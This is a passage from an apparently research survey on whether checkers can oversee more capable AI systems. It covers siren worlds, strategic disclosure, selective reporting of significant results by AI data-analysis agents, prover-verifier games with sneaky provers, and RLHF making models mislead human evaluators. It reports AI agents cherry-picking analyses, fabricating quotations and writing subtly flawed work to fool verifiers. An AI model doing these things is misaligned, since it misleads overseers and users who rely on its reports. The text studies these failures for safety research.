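The scheme also needs a flawless filter, so it applies only where a program can recognize a solution. It assumes that a typical solution is harmless. Christiano notes that if almost all cancer cures also wiped out humanity, taking the choice away from the genie would not help.

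The assumption about the genies' motives drew the most criticism. Commenters argued that genies might coordinate without communicating, each predicting that the others would follow the same policy, and could all answer "no" until the search reached a proof with a harmful message in it. Another commenter pointed out that a genie can prove a "yes" but not a "no", so its false "no" answers are bits it can choose. Christiano at first replied that no genie would gain anything by sacrificing itself for the others, but he later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". His diagnosis holds up better than his remedy, because requiring a unique acceptable output removes the freedom to choose only if the checker can tell that the output is unique.

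### Siren worlds

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) describes another thought experiment, in which people have forced a malicious superintelligent AI to carry out every step of its task honestly. The AI designs possible futures, people inspect them, and if they approve of one, an accompanying plan brings it about. The AI can choose only which futures to present. A future is too complicated to inspect completely, so people rely on limited criteria, including their values and the follow-up questions they think to ask. The AI can look for a future that satisfies all of these criteria but is horrible in ways nobody checks, which Armstrong calls a siren world.

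Even without malice, a search that ranks all possible futures by how much they appeal to inspectors will select "marketing worlds", which are optimized for seeming good. Armstrong compares a superintelligence that looks after independently happy people with one that controls puppets. On any scale of visible happiness known to both, the one controlling puppets can score higher.

Armstrong suggests searching less hard. People could choose at random among futures they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also limit the candidates to the results of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million futures. He thinks a marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

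Some commenters doubted the premise because nobody can search through possible universes. The reply was that the same problem arises whenever an AI simulates the consequences of a plan and asks people to approve it after a quick look. Others argued that good things tend to occur together. Engineers who optimize a car for speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic even if nobody asks them to, so a society optimized for liberty and education would probably do well on other measures too. A defender of the argument replied that even if some worlds are good in both respects, the world that scores highest in one may not be good in the other. Physics links the car's qualities, and it is unclear whether any similar constraint links looking happy to being happy.

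A commenter raised an objection to the remedy that seems harder to answer, suggesting that an AI with slightly botched values could produce futures that resemble siren worlds, and that such AIs may be much more common than ones with the right values. Choosing at random among acceptable futures is safe only if most of them are good. Years later, Armstrong largely agreed that carefully modeling our uncertainty about values could deal with the problem, but thought some pressure against optimization might still be useful.

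A perfect checker would reject a siren world because it is a bad future. The thought experiment therefore applies to checkers that can verify whatever they inspect but cannot inspect everything.

### When true evidence misleads

Economists have analyzed a similar situation, where a sender may withhold facts but may not lie. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) includes a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who can verify any claim the seller makes. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the buyer assumed that a silent seller had an average product, worth 50, every seller with a better one would reveal it. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would reveal their quality too, and so on. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that a silent seller has the worst product, so the seller can't mislead the buyer by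 choosing which facts to reveal.

This result requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information and could reveal it at no cost. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the unraveling stops if the buyer is unsure whether the seller knows anything. If there is an even chance that the seller never learned the quality, sellers in this example who know theirs is below about 41 can stay silent, and the buyer will assume it is about 41. Someone who reads one analysis without knowing how many others the analyst ran is in much the same position as Dye's buyer.

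In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein consider a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. Whether the request deserves approval depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check at most one. Beforehand, the listener sets a rule for what to check and when to accept. Suppose the facts are two independent scores between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the request deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the first score and accepts 1/2 or more will be wrong 25% of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score to show, and requiring at least 2/3, reduces this to about 17%.

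The speaker's selection thus helps a listener who demands a higher score to allow for it, but some errors are unavoidable. A deserving case may share its first score with one undeserving case and its second score with another. Whichever score the listener checks in the deserving case, one of the undeserving cases could show the same number. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probabilities of error in three such cases add up to at least 1. Selection stops misleading the listener entirely only if no deserving case can be imitated in this way.

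Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) removes even the option of staying silent. A prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. A perfectly accurate investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

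The judge has no false beliefs, but her verdicts are wrong for 30 defendants, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Knowing how the evidence was produced protects her from being deceived, but the prosecutor can still influence her verdicts. The prosecutor loses that power if the judge chooses the investigation herself or if they both want the same verdicts. An AI agent that decides which test to run on a dataset has some of the prosecutor's power, even if it reports every result.

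### Twenty analyses of noise

Suppose an analyst has data in which nothing affects anything, and tries 20 independent, defensible analyses. Each uses the conventional 5% level of significance, which means that it has a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none. The chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the analyst reports only that result, a reviewer can confirm that the data are genuine, the code runs, the method is appropriate and the arithmetic is right. The report still misleads, because a reader will assume the result had a 5% chance of turning up when it had a 64% chance. A reader who knew about all 20 attempts could use a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which would bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%.

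Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive among 20 of them would usually be below 64%. But an AI agent can easily run more than 20, and with 100 independent analyses the chance is over 99%.

### Selective reporting by AI agents

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI agents this kind of task. They simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants, measuring nine outcomes after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. The researchers told the agents that their team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore the data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

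Even if the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would produce a significant result only about 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have used other choices, such as which participants to include. It did almost as well on data from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure the treatment had no effect, reporting significant results in 97% of 102 datasets.

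These agents were asked for something compelling, so the rates do not show what they would do with a neutral request. The rates also do not show an intent to mislead, since the agents were also told to discuss the fact that the finding was exploratory. In a separate test on immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had already used the data to decide which analyses to count.

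A plausible explanation for a result can make it harder to notice that the result was selected. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, and Claude supplied a plausible explanation for each spurious finding.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether reviewers can detect selection by reading the final report. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

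An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers often disagreed, so their approval is weak evidence that any particular analysis was sound. But neither side's reports passed the AI review significantly more often than the other's, which suggests that careful review of individual reports would not have revealed the bias. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the latest models seem to resist being steered by assigned beliefs in this way, so the size of the effect may already be out of date.

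Selective reporting also occurs in machine learning research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

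AI agents do not always report their results selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the code and model calls behind two papers by AI agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents report selectively.

### Comparing the remedies

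Requiring a canonical output, such as Christiano's earliest proof, leaves the system no choice if the checker can confirm that the system followed the rule. Confirming this is often harder than confirming that the output is correct. Checking a proof is easy, but showing that no shorter one exists may be infeasible. The rule can also lower quality, since choosing the first software library in alphabetical order ignores how good it is. If the user instead draws at random from a list of valid options, the system can't favor one item, but it may still control what goes on the list.

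Pre-registration fixes the analysis before anyone sees the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents particularly need it, because an extra run costs pennies and the number of defensible designs is vast. In its example, researchers could conclude that language models show human-like anchoring (a bias toward a number seen earlier), no anchoring, or the reverse, depending on which design they reported.

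A plan can still leave room for selection. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to choose the defensible approach that best matched a hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote a plan that would count either of two results as support, compared with 1 of 20 runs without the instruction. If either of two independent tests can count as support, a 5% false positive rate nearly doubles. An agent with access to the data could also run the analysis first and write the plan afterwards.

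Holding back some of the data avoids that problem. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of the agent's search with a final test on data the agent did not use in its search. In the 20-analysis example, a false result that survived the search would have a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, so the overall false-positive rate would fall from 64% to about 3%. But this leaves less data for the search, and some real effects will go unnoticed.

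If the agent cannot edit the log, disclosing every attempt lets readers make the kind of inference that Milgrom's buyer makes. But a complete log can still record a biased search. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over the ten rounds, before they chose what to report. All 100 attempts by one agent could therefore be slanted.

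Their solution is to compare a reported result with a large set of analyses by agents with different beliefs. The m-value is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction, so a small value marks an unusual result. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question for about $100. Of the results human researchers reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected from random selection. The m-value depends on which agents and prompts generate the comparison set, and an unusual analysis can also be the best one.

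Gunsilius and colleagues take advantage of the fact that an AI agent, unlike a human analyst, can be restarted with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it on random subsamples of the data and multiply the reported p-value by

λ = P(agent picks this analysis | result at least as favorable) / P(agent picks this analysis).

If the results don't influence the agent's choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. For GPT-6-Luna on the simulated trials, the median λ was 19, which turns a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With 640 reruns per analysis, the correction reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. It also missed more real effects. When the program truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a version with 240 reruns detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

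In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the method could not estimate a correction. The method also does not account for a researcher who keeps rewording the prompt until the agent returns a result they like. It depends on the agent's own description of which analysis it ran, so it can correct for selection only if the agent reports this accurately.

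## Experiments that train a model to fool a checker

Kirchner and colleagues tested their game by replacing the theorem's ideal deceiver with a real language model and training it to fool the verifier. The tasks were grade-school word problems, each with a single numerical answer that a program can compare with an answer key. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to have enough of them. The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

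### How the training works

In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. This is much like training a reward model for RLHF, except that the answer key replaces human preferences. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains against it with reinforcement learning, with a role assigned at random for each problem. In the sneaky role, the prover is asked to include a subtle flaw as "an additional study aid" and told it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

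After each round, the prover's new solutions are added to the verifier's training data, which accumulates across rounds, and both models restart from their original weights. A trick that worked in one round is likely to fail in the next because the verifier has trained on examples of it. The two models train on separate halves of the problems, so the verifier cannot memorize the answers to the prover's problems.

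The prover's reward depends on how its solutions compare with each other. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′, and the reward is then:

| Verifier score | Solution fits the role | Solution does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Above the batch average (V′ > 0) | V′ | −V′ |
| At or below the average | −1 | −1 |

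Suppose the sneaky prover writes a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.8, a correct one with 0.3 and another wrong one with −1.1. Their rewards are 0.8, −0.3 and −1. The correct solution fails at the sneaky task but earns more than the unconvincing wrong one, whereas the theorem requires every wrong solution to earn more than any correct one.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the reward that followed the theorem worked less well because it drove the two provers into different styles, so the verifier may have learned to recognize which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the reward in the table, the model was almost perfect at the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the reward that followed the theorem, the two kinds of solution remained easy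 to tell apart throughout.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with the one they had rewarded only for correct answers, which had begun to solve each problem in several ways. To measure the effect on readers, they asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They told participants that there might not be time to read everything.

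Raters made 15,983 judgments in the study. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the correctness-only prover's solutions, and the decline was largest on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a check would be most useful. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, because raters had to judge the whole solution and not just its final answer. A rater who rejected a garbled derivation that ended in the right number would presumably have been marked wrong.

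The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent. Over successive rounds it solved more problems, and raters judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the raters did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, but no better. The game therefore seems to have preserved legibility that training for correctness alone would have destroyed.

According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it did with correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for correctness-only training, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

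Kirchner and colleagues give two reasons why this may be an overestimate. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and these tasks may need different kinds of writing. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

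A comparison of existing models gives mixed evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* ranked 12 open models by how well much weaker models could complete their reasoning. This measure had a correlation of −0.39 with accuracy, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy, came first, so high accuracy does not rule out reasoning that weaker models can use. The study included only problems that all the larger models had solved, so it cannot show whether their wrong answers were easy to detect.

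### What the sneaky prover learned

In one of the sneaky prover's first-round problems, John spends three hours on three exams, including 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second. Almost every line of the prover's solution is wrong. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

In a problem from a later round, Tom and Jerry are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow logically from that error, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person owes $100 instead of $75.

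To see whether this change was typical, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average portion became sounder over the rounds, while the worst portion of each solution remained very poor. The errors had become fewer and more concentrated. They were subtle for the much smaller verifier, but GPT-4 could still find them. Another solution from the same stage as the paint example, also with a high verifier score, states that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14, which most people would notice at once.

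It is much less certain that people found the later errors harder to spot. Raters' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten raters, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could have caused the decline. The paper's abstract reports the finding without this warning.

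The evidence that the verifier improved is better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, which shared no weights with a helpful prover, to attack it. These attackers generally needed more training to succeed in later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against the verifier with a thousandth, some attacks worked until the last of the five rounds. For most attacks, success meant that at least 95% of the solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier that passed this test could still have accepted many individual wrong solutions.

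All these sneaky provers were rewarded for being wrong. Their success shows what weaknesses optimization can find in a checker, but not how often a model would deceive a checker if nobody rewarded it for errors. Another variant comes closer to this question because it had no sneaky role and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct or the training budget ran out. Against a weak enough verifier, pursuing a higher score was enough to push the prover below 20%, so legibility gaming can arise even when nobody asks for wrong answers.

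When the verifier learned from these failures, the prover generally took longer to reach the same point in later rounds. Raters' accuracy did not change significantly across three rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot and is weak evidence that there was no effect. A verifier may become harder to fool without the prover's solutions becoming easier for people to judge.

A model can also deceive a checker without being trained to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to graduate-level science questions and told to argue for wrong ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and had to maintain a convincing defense, the number rose to 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. A model trained for thousands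 of rounds against the same checker might succeed more often.

Later designs apply the adversarial game to individual steps instead of judging a whole solution by its final answer. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" replaces one step of a correct solution with a flawed one. Another model then repeatedly finishes the solution from each version to confirm that the new step is wrong. *SPC* uses the pair in the game only if the original step leads to the correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This excludes errors that the model sometimes repairs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) likewise trains a generator to corrupt correct steps in increasingly subtle ways while a reward model learns to detect the errors.

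### How large the verifier should be

The game worked much the same way when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one of these provers wrote at length about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this limited may be unable to check even simple arithmetic and so may reward text unrelated to the problem.

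A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. However, they tuned the mixture of training data only for the verifier a thousandth the prover's size, and they could not rule out that other settings would have helped. The human ratings for the equal-sized verifier also come from the pilot.

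*TraceForge* (2026) reports the opposite. Its critic had to distinguish genuine reasoning by one family of models from another model's imitations. When the critic was smaller than the imitator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps and gave the imitator nothing useful to learn from, so the developers made the critic at least as large. Recognizing an author's style is a different task from judging correctness, and the best size for a checker may depend on the task. If a checker does have a minimum size relative to the model it checks, that would matter for human oversight, because people do not become more capable when developers build larger models.

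### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained the solver, a small open model called Llama-2-7b-chat, only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. A translator based on the same model rewrites the solver's work.

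In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A smaller verifier scores the outputs of both roles. Completeness here only requires the verifier to accept translations with correct answers, since the translator is not responsible for the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee prove that the game's equilibria correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

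They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy almost had to match the solver's. The gap between the translator and the older method is harder to interpret. The older method used a single model that had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They had also changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss and the scaling of the reward, and they stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover no longer caught up with the helpful one. The 22.3% is therefore not a good estimate of the tax in Kirchner and colleagues' original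 experiment.

Showing that the tax has disappeared also requires evidence that the translations are legible. Kim and Lee did not run a human study. They judged legibility from sample outputs, which generally became shorter and more structured. One sample gives reason for caution because its translation omits a step. The problem says that a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and asks for the total. The trained solver correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translation from the final round includes 42 and 126 but gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

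The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two calculations and gives 126 as its answer. To tell the two translations apart, the verifier has to identify that the problem requires a total and do the missing addition itself. Based only on the visible steps, the wrong answer looks better supported. In this case, translation made a correct solution shorter and harder to check.

### When the solver is wrong

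The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator has to present those wrong answers too. In the game that Kim and Lee analyze, the translator's reward rises with the verifier's score as long as it keeps the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator is trying to trick the verifier, like the sneaky one. This does no harm at an equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer. During training, however, the model that users are meant to rely on is rewarded for making wrong answers convincing.

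The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice is different. For each solution, the translator writes four versions, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores so that the four have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any version that changes the solver's answer receives −2, and so does a faithful version whose score is average or below. A faithful version with an above-average score receives that score as its reward if the solver was right, and the negative of the score if the solver was wrong. For four faithful versions, the rewards might be:

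| Rescaled verifier score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

The flat penalty counteracts the minus sign, which appears to discourage convincing presentations of wrong answers. With only four versions, a rescaled score cannot exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer is penalized less than an unconvincing one. A version scoring just above the average gets the highest reward. Training makes higher-rewarded versions more likely, which should raise the average that later versions have to beat.

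The published reward therefore weakens the incentive to make wrong answers convincing but does not remove it. Its formula also penalizes a translator as heavily for correcting the solver's mistake as for introducing a new one. Figures for accuracy and faithfulness do not measure how convincing the translations of wrong answers became, so that would have to be measured separately.

When the solver is wrong, developers could reward the translator most for its least convincing version. That would encourage the translator to expose errors, but in its faithful role it does not see the correct answer, so it would have to learn to recognize signs of a mistake in the solver's work.

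### Rewarding reasoning that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, REMUL, in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. It is meant to produce reasoning that actually leads to the stated answer. REMUL cuts off a "speaker" model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models each continue from all three points. The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the same answer, up to a maximum of nine. The method has no verifier giving verdicts and no sneaky role.

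The speaker earns the same reward for the listeners' agreement when the answer is wrong. It could therefore earn the full reward by misleading all three listeners in the same way, or by announcing its answer in the first line. The results offer some evidence that it did not learn to reveal its answers early. When the researchers made the speaker answer partway through its reasoning, it needed more of the reasoning to answer correctly after training than before.

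With this reward alone, average accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points for one speaker, Qwen3-14B, and 2.2 for another, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Adding a reward for correctness did not help, because the two rewards interfered with each other. Sivakumaran and colleagues got better results by training separately on correct final answers, without applying that training signal to the reasoning. Qwen3's accuracy then rose 1.8 points above its original level. When a hint in the question changed its answer, it also acknowledged this 2.5 points more often than before.

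Like Kim and Lee's system, REMUL trains for correctness and clarity separately and seems to avoid a loss of accuracy. Its evidence on legibility is also limited. A language model rated the clarity of Qwen3's reasoning at 93.2 on average before training and 94.1 after, and no human raters took part. Neither the clarity ratings nor the listeners' agreement shows whether a reader could detect a wrong answer.

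### Side effects of training on wrong solutions

Adversarial training needs convincing errors, and producing them might affect the model in other ways. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy declined toward the end of each round. They suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. They mainly measured accuracy and legibility on math problems, which would not show whether the model's behavior changed elsewhere.

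*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes. The researchers collected wrong answers to grade-school math problems and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For a problem whose correct answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution sets up the calculation properly but gives 110, while one at the highest level misreads several quantities and gives 240. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level, then asked them unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst.

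The same pattern appeared with trivia, cooking and sports. The less a model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. After training, it answered open-ended questions incorrectly but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment. Filters that look for harmful training data would offer little protection. When the researchers taught models single false facts about current events, two such filters flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset.

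These results do not transfer directly to prover-verifier games. A successful sneaky prover makes small, plausible errors, which resemble the mildest level in this study. But Kim and Lee's sneaky translator is given the correct answer before it argues for another, so its argument can hardly reflect a mistaken belief. The training methods also differ, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their models to imitate wrong answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

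The most important difference may be whether the training prompts ask for wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked a model for wrong answers but deleted the request before training, so the model learned to answer ordinary questions wrongly. A sneaky prover is explicitly asked for a flawed solution throughout its training. Other researchers have found that including such requests in training, a technique known as inoculation prompting, can reduce the misalignment that harmful training data causes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether it also works for answers that are merely false.

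## Experiments that train models on human approval

The sneaky provers in these games learned to deceive because researchers rewarded them for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF can unintentionally teach a model to mislead people. Because the reward model imitates hurried raters, a model that learns to exploit the reward model might also learn to exploit people.

That last step could easily fail, because the model never interacts with people during training, and many tricks that raise an automatic score are obvious to a human reader. In one earlier case, a model trained to score well on a standard measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries. The more worrying possibility is that the tricks also fool people. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry", to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to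 produce.

### Two tasks with hurried evaluators

The first task was reading comprehension. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the second task, the model wrote short Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

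Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B for the passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They tried two reward models for the passages. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. A general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

Human ratings of programs were too few to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's results correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

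After training, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than average. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

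The freelancers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so the freelancers had to skim or search it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved them more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

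| | Passages, task-specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF (about 100 in each setting), so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

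Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The effect was also widespread rather than limited to a few gullible people. On passages, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, and on programs they rose for 90%. The result for programs is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it rests on ten students.

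People also became more confident in their mistakes. On the passages, more of them said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that such programs often contain bugs.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs with the evaluators' comments. In one example, the model wrongly answered that redirecting funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money. Before RLHF, it gave a general argument about subscriptions. After RLHF, it supported the same wrong answer with long fabricated quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

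In other cases the quotations were real, but the model had picked fragments that seemed to support the wrong answer. This is harder to catch because an evaluator who checks the passage will find the quotation there. The arguments were also more consistent after RLHF. The model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the problem. Now it usually stuck to its answer, and its errors of cause and effect were harder to notice.

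The programs became harder to read. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job each) and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on running tests, and these programs often passed simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

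RLHF also removed some mistakes that evaluators routinely look for. In one problem, a program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line. Before RLHF, the model's program used data from the two previous customers without checking that there were two, a classic error that the evaluator spotted by reading the code. The program written after RLHF was also wrong, but it avoided this error and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

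Researchers at Anthropic used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model's programs, it did little better than guessing, possibly because the model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

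### Rewarding true correctness

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the passage model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the earlier experiment.

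The comparison for programs is fairly clean, since the main change was from two easy tests to the full set. Evaluators became more confident in their verdicts and better calibrated, which suggests that a more thorough check can reduce the problem.

The result for passages is harder to interpret. The answer key did not reward good arguments, and the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure". Similarly, when Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to check math solutions, training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to judge. The passage experiment therefore does not show what would happen with a reward model that scored arguments accurately.

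### What the models could not see

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work. When they reran the training on passages with the original code and the general reward model, the score again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model had stopped choosing between the answers. It gave the same answer in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model answered B 88.5% of the time.

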